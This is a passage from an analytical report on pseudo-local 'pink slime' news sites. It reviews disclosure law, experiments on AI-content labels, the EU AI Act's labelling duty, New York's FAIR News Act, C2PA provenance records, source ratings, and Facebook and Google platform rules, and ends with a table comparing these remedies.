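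The court has, however, accepted disclosure requirements in elections and lobbying. Its 2010 *Citizens United* decision freed companies to spend on elections but upheld, by eight votes to one, the rules requiring them to disclose that spending. In 1954 it upheld an earlier lobbying law and read it as covering people who stir up an "artificially stimulated letter campaign" to Congress. Pseudo-local sites also differ from McIntyre's leaflets because they mislead readers about their source, whereas an unsigned leaflet is openly anonymous.

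Small groups have a stronger case for privacy. New Mexico's law sets no minimum contribution for disclosure, so an organization as small as Preserve Knox County would have to report the name, address and employer of every contributor if it spent just over $2,500 on advertisements. Acutus contacted an AI safety campaigner's clients, and a public list of donors and their employers would give a similar operator many more people to bother. The Albuquerque Journal reports that the ethics commission has also sued New Mexico Safety Over Profit, which describes itself as a network of people harmed by corporations and has declined to name its members.

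Legislators could address much of this objection by exempting small donations and keeping home addresses private. Elevate's only contributor gave $3.67 million, so even a generous exemption would not have covered that donation.

Narrowing the press exemption is riskier. Napoli's stricter test would give a government commission more power to decide who counts as a journalist, and it would also apply to outlets other than pink slime sites. He suggests that someone could have made a legitimate complaint that Fox News was not acting as a press outlet when it broadcast election-rigging claims that its executives knew were false. Another commission might apply the same reasoning to a newspaper whose investigations had annoyed the president.

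A requirement to name whoever paid for an article avoids that problem, because it applies equally to real and imitation newspapers. Both the EU regulation and the old postal law work this way. Such a rule would not cover an owner who publishes slanted stories simply because he agrees with them, but in that case there may be no hidden funder to name.

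## Labels, provenance records and platform rules

A rule requiring publishers to name whoever paid for an article would reveal what pseudo-local sites most need to hide. Most of the remedies that governments and technology companies have adopted disclose other facts, such as whether software wrote the text or which company signed the file. Researchers have run many experiments on AI labels, but hardly anyone has measured the effects of platforms' rules.

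### How readers respond to AI labels

An AI label is a notice that a text or image was made wholly or partly by AI. Supporters of labels expect readers to treat a text more carefully once they know a machine wrote it. In most experiments, labels made readers only slightly more careful.

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed 1,976 Americans 16 headlines each, some written by journalists and some by ChatGPT. Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered people's ratings of its accuracy and their willingness to share it by 2.66 percentage points. Labelling false headlines as false lowered the ratings by 9.33 points. The AI label lowered ratings whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or ChatGPT had written it.

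In a second experiment, the researchers found out why. Readers who got no explanation assumed that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. When the researchers told readers that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft, the label no longer made them sceptical.

In mid-2024, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt gave 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page (*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, 2025). For some readers, the article ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated it. The notice lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1 per cent of the scale's range. It also reduced readers' interest in the policy but had no significant effect on their support for it.

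The label had a smaller effect on accuracy ratings among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. Public awareness of the technology was low at the time of the study, so the effect may have shrunk since.

For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues asked 1,601 Americans in July 2024 about one of four little-discussed policies, such as importing medicines, and then had them read an AI-written argument for it. Support rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and by almost the same amount whether the message carried an AI label or no label. The 95 per cent range for the difference runs from 1.73 points less persuasion with the label to 1.96 points more, so the label removed at most a little under a fifth of the effect.

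The notice in that test described the author as an "expert AI model", which may have put readers off less than a plainer notice would. But Wang and colleagues used a plain notice, and it didn't change support for the policy either, so people can evidently trust an article a little less and still agree with it.

A notice that "an industry group paid for this" might be more useful than one that "AI wrote this", because information about motives may matter more than information about software. In an experiment described earlier, a warning about political bias weakened the chatbot's effect.

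### The cost to honest publishers

Several experiments found that labels also reduce belief in accurate material, and sometimes increase belief in false material. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,354 people in the United States and the EU judged the claims in 24 social media posts with pictures. People tended to read the AI label as a sign that the claim was false. This helped them with false claims illustrated with AI images, and they correctly rejected 84.9 per cent of these when the images were labelled, compared with 82.1 per cent when they were not. But the labels also made them less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

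In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) studied 433 people in China who read science posts written by GPT-4. A label made accurate posts seem less credible and false ones more credible. The two studies differ on how labels affect false AI-made material, but in both, labels made accurate material less credible.

A pseudo-local news operator that already hides its owner is much less likely than an honest newsroom to follow a labelling rule. If readers learn to expect labels, they may assume a reporter wrote an unlabelled article. The image study found something similar with photographs, but nobody seems to have tested this with local news articles.

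Publishers also have a reason not to disclose that they use AI. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), which reviews research on labels, cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people lost trust in whoever disclosed using AI, even when the disclosure was compulsory. It also cites a study in which readers who saw detailed notices in news articles checked sources more often, but reported less trust and subscribed less.

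The loss may be smaller in practice. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 UK adults a real article with either a news agency photograph or a close AI copy, each with or without a label. The share who signed up for the publisher's newsletter ranged from 36.5 to 39.3 per cent across the groups, so neither the AI picture nor the label made a measurable difference.

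People who believed the picture was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up for the newsletter, even when the picture was real. The researchers conclude that these beliefs drive behaviour. But they asked about the picture only after people had decided whether to sign up, and people who disliked the publisher might have been more likely to call its photograph fake. Nearly half of those who saw the real photograph without a credit thought AI had made it.

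*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which readers trusted AI-labelled articles less, even though they considered them accurate and fair. Listing an article's sources reduced this loss of trust. A source list could also expose a slanted site. Acutus's internal source list for its article on pharmacy benefit managers included "PhRMA statements", and readers would have learned far more from seeing that than from an AI label.

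### The EU's labelling duty

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who uses AI professionally to write or alter text that informs the public on matters of public interest to label it, unless an exception applies. This duty has applied since August 2, 2026, although an amendment that year delayed other parts of the act. Articles published before August need no label. Companies that provide AI systems have a separate duty to mark their output so that other software can detect it. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, only this second duty had a grace period, which gave companies with systems already on the market until December 2 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

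The duty covers a great deal of local news. In its guidelines of July 20, the European Commission (2026) gives the example of an AI summary on a newspaper's website that covers an article about a town council's decision. A story about a solar permit or an AI bill would clearly count too.

A publisher can leave the label off if it meets two conditions:

1. A person with relevant knowledge has examined the substance of the text, or an editor has exercised real control over it. Either way, someone must have checked the facts. Spell-checking, automated review and cursory approval don't count, and the exception lapses if AI makes substantive changes afterwards.
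2. A person or company holds editorial responsibility for the text. The guidelines add that contact details should be easy to find.

Acutus was an American site, but its typical 44-second review makes it a good test case. That review closely resembles one of the Commission's examples of inadequate review, in which one AI system reviews another's articles and a human editor makes a superficial grammar check.

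Acutus would almost certainly have needed labels. Even if the operator had read the drafts before publication, that would not have been enough, because the law requires a fact-check and many of the published stories still carried the verdict "needs_revision". The second condition would have been harder to meet, because the site did not name anyone responsible.

Readers would have learned from those labels that AI generated the articles, but not who operated the site or which client was behind any article.

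Readers could learn more from the exception than from the label, since a publisher that wants to avoid labelling has to accept responsibility openly. But the guidelines let the publisher identify a "function" instead of a person, so the words "managing editor" and an email address might be enough. A determined sponsor could also hire someone to check the facts, and an article that is accurate but selective, as most pink slime appears to be, would pass. Metric Media's templated stories would probably not need a label at all, because a program that fills in fixed sentences is unlikely to count as an AI system under the act.

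Enforcement depends mainly on national authorities, who first have to discover that AI wrote an unlabelled text. Machine-readable marks may help a little. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that the company has signed the EU's voluntary code and that Claude models launched in the EU since August 2 will support such marks from the start.

*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), warns that paraphrasing can defeat every method of watermarking text, and that detection works less well on short passages. Pink slime articles tend to be short. Detectors that look for AI's writing style also struggle with rewritten text.

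### New York's bill

New York's legislature passed a labelling bill, the FAIR News Act, in June 2026 and sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul. Cox (2026), in *New York Legislature Passes Bill Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated News*, reports that the bill would require news organizations operating in the state to disclose when AI has substantially or wholly generated published content.

The bill's exception differs from the EU's. According to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act Heads to Hochul for Signature* (2026), publishers would not have to label anything eligible for copyright registration. US copyright protects only human authorship, so the exception would depend on how much a person contributed to the text rather than whether anyone checked it. An editor who carefully checked an AI summary without changing its wording might therefore have to label it, while an operator who used an AI draft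 to attack a bill might not, if they rewrote enough of it.

The bill seems to have been aimed more at real newsrooms than at imitations. TheWrap's *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content* quotes support from unions for journalists, writers and directors, and the president of the NewsGuild of New York called the bill a first step towards holding media companies accountable for their use of AI. Ethics and Journalism's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* warns of First Amendment problems. A court might be more sceptical of requiring newspapers to disclose their own methods than of the campaign-spending disclosure rules that the Supreme Court has upheld.

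### AI text in genuine newspapers

Real newspapers already publish a good deal of unlabelled AI text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) analysed 186,000 articles that about 1,500 papers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram's AI detector classified about 9 per cent of them as partly or fully AI-generated. The researchers checked 200 of the flagged articles by hand and found that 94 per cent of the publishers had not disclosed using AI.

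AI text was more common in smaller, local papers and under certain owners. Pseudo-local sites imitate these papers, many of which are short of staff. A reader who treated undisclosed AI use as proof of deception would therefore suspect many struggling but genuine newsrooms. The same reader would also suspect The Washington Post, The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal, whose opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as their news articles to contain AI-generated text. Many of the flagged opinion pieces carried the bylines of prominent public figures.

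How much AI text a site publishes is more informative than whether it publishes any. The same company's detector marked 97 per cent of Acutus's articles as partly or fully AI-written. But a high percentage can't distinguish a site with a hidden sponsor from an AI-written subscription site like South Shore News.

The best argument for labels also comes from the newspaper study, where articles that the detector flagged were 8.2 times as likely as the others to contain invented claims. If AI-written news is less reliable on average, the small drop in belief that labels cause is at least partly justified.

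### What a provenance record proves

A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that states who published it and how it was made or edited. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of projects by Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. For a newspaper's photograph of a council meeting, it works roughly like this:

1. The camera or editing software writes a list of statements about the picture, such as where it came from, how someone edited it and whether AI was involved.
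2. The software ties the list to that particular file mathematically, so that a later change to the picture will show.
3. The signer, which could be the camera maker or the newspaper, adds a digital signature backed by a certificate of its identity.
4. A reader's software checks the signature and compares the file with the record.

If the check succeeds, the reader knows who signed the record and that nobody has altered its statements. The picture itself has weaker protection. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticises the standard for leaving parts of a file outside the check, and says some of the standard's promoters have exaggerated what it does.

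A missing provenance record does not prove anything about where content came from. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that publishers can choose whether to use provenance records and that screenshots and most uploads remove the data. A photograph that spreads through Facebook would often lose its record. In the focus groups for the image-label study, some participants were surprised at how easily anyone can remove such data.

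Provenance records suit pictures better than text. A camera can record when it captured an image, and some camera models have signed their pictures since 2023. An article has no moment of capture, and its text can be retyped by a person or reworded by a language model, as the models used by DC Weekly and Prism did with other outlets' stories. Neither kind of copy would carry the original publisher's signature.

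Text also has fewer places to store a provenance record. Young and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the C2PA standard worked only for text in formats such as PDF and Office documents. A newer version, 2.4, has three methods for text, including one for web pages, according to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*.

One method hides the provenance record in invisible characters that survive copying and pasting. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, object that this breaks the rules of Unicode, the standard that computers use to represent writing. The record would also be lost if someone rewrote the text.

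Better technology would not solve the main problem with a site that hides its sponsor. C2PA's *Content Credentials* explains that the organization's trust model rests on the signer's identity. If the invented Alder Falls Ledger obtained a certificate in its own company's name, it could sign every article, and every check would succeed. The record would correctly show that the Ledger had published the story, but not that an industry group had paid for it. If the Ledger added a statement that it had no sponsors, the signature would prove only that the Ledger had made that statement.

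Provenance records would be more useful against sites that steal a real newspaper's name, because the impostor couldn't produce the paper's signature. This works only if readers expect a signature and notice when it is missing. Young and colleagues warn that authentic material without a record could lose credibility, which would hurt small papers that can't afford to adopt the system. No published experiment appears to have tested whether provenance records change how people respond to pseudo-local news.

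### Ratings for whole outlets

A source rating applies to an outlet rather than a single article, so it can reflect the outlet's ownership and past conduct. NewsGuard's browser extension, for example, put a green or red badge beside links in search results and social media feeds.

In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions* (2022), Aslett and colleagues report a 2020 field experiment on a browser extension that displays credibility badges for news sources. They surveyed 3,337 Americans, had a randomly chosen group install the extension, and collected browsing data from 968 participants. After three weeks, they detected no average change in how much low-quality news people read. The badges also did not reduce belief in popular false claims about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The heaviest readers of misinformation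 showed signs of having switched to better sources.

The result is weak evidence about pink slime in particular. If 3.7 per cent of the 968 people had visited a pink slime site, as in the 2020 browsing study, that would be about 36 people across the groups with and without badges. Even if the badges had kept half of the potential visitors away from such sites, the effect would have been hard to detect.

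A newer experiment shows that information about an outlet can influence what people choose to read. In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) asked 2,011 Americans to choose between pairs of posts from Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News and an invented outlet called AI News. The researchers told participants beforehand that AI News published without human involvement. Participants rated news attributed to AI as poorly as news from the other side's partisan outlet, and strongly preferred outlets that shared their politics.

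A bad rating could therefore put some readers off a pseudo-local site, but those who like its politics might be harder to deter. The participants also chose among famous national outlets. A rating might have more influence on how readers judge an unfamiliar local title, which has no reputation.

Ratings may influence publishers more than readers. After NewsGuard gave Courier Newsroom a failing rating in 2020, Courier added a statement of its political values to its sites. It may have had other reasons, but unlike the operators of DC Weekly, it wanted to be taken seriously as a news organization.

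Raters also have to find a site before they can rate it, and Acutus went unnoticed for months. Their definitions are open to dispute, as with NewsGuard's decision to list States Newsroom as pink slime. But once somebody has identified a site's backers, readers can learn about them from a well-made rating, which they can't do from an AI label.

### Facebook's and Google's rules

In August 2020 Facebook barred news publishers with direct ties to political organizations from its news section. It also stopped them from using an exemption that let news outlets promote political stories without the usual notice of who had paid. These publishers could still post and advertise.

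The rule was based mainly on who owned or ran a publisher. It fit Courier, whose majority owner was then the political non-profit Acronym, but was a poor fit for Metric Media, a private company whose political connections came through its clients and its executives' other businesses.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the sites' traffic before and after the rule. Facebook was still an important source of their visits around the November 2020 election, after it had announced the rule, and both Metric Media and Courier were spending far more on Facebook advertising by 2024. The rule didn't keep the networks off Facebook, but it was meant to make such advertising more open, not to stop it, so the increased spending doesn't show that it failed.

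Unpaid posts linking to Metric Media fell between 2020 and 2022. The rule could have contributed, but so could the absence of a presidential race in 2022.

Google's March 2024 rule against "scaled content abuse" prohibits publishing large numbers of pages mainly to rank in search results instead of helping readers. Google can lower an offending site's ranking or remove the site from the results. The rule applies whether people or software wrote the pages, so a newspaper does not break it just by using AI. A related rule prohibits buying expired web addresses and filling them with low-quality pages to exploit the old sites' standing.

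Google said in April 2024 that its changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal material in search results by 45 per cent. The company's own figure covers the whole web and includes the effect of improvements to its ranking system as well as the new rules. It doesn't measure traffic to pseudo-local sites.

Drew Chapin and Prism's Daniel Koren blamed search engines for their sites' small audiences, which fits the idea that search engines keep many such sites out of sight. But both men had reasons to play down their sites' reach, and new websites often rank poorly even when they break no rules.

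Other evidence is less encouraging. NewsGuard's count of AI content farms kept growing after Google's rule took effect, and the owners of Brown Brothers Media still claim a large audience. The rule doesn't necessarily keep a site out of chatbots' answers either. Guerra and colleagues got planted pages into those answers even from new domains.

A small advocacy site might never break the rule. Acutus published fewer than one article a day. The Mount Vernon News had not let its web address expire, so the rule on expired addresses wouldn't have applied to its sale. Both companies can also change their rules. Half of the participants in the image-label focus groups worried about how a platform or authority might use its power to decide what gets a label, and the same worry applies to a company that decides which newsrooms people can find.

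The table compares these remedies with the tip sheet that DeLuca's team tested at Yale.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Measured effect | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label: belief and sharing | Altay and Gilardi, headlines; Wang and colleagues, a news page | Down 2.66 points for headlines; accuracy down 4.1 per cent of the scale for the page | Owner and funder |
| AI label: persuasion | Gallegos and colleagues, policy messages | No detectable change; at most 1.73 of 9.74 points lost | Owner and funder |
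| Provenance record | No test with readers of pseudo-local news | Unknown | Funder, and whether the story is true |
| Source rating | Aslett and colleagues, browsing data from 2020 | No detectable average change in three weeks; possible gains among the heaviest readers of misinformation | Sites and funders the rater hasn't found |
| Facebook's 2020 rule | Counts of posts and advertising | No measured effect on traffic | Political clients of private companies |
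| Google's 2024 rule | Google's own figure; operators' accounts | 45 per cent less low-quality material in results overall; no figure for pseudo-local sites | Owner and funder; small sites may escape the rule |
| Tip sheet | DeLuca's team, choice between sites | Preference for the algorithmic site down from 46 to 41 per cent | Any funder the site doesn't name |
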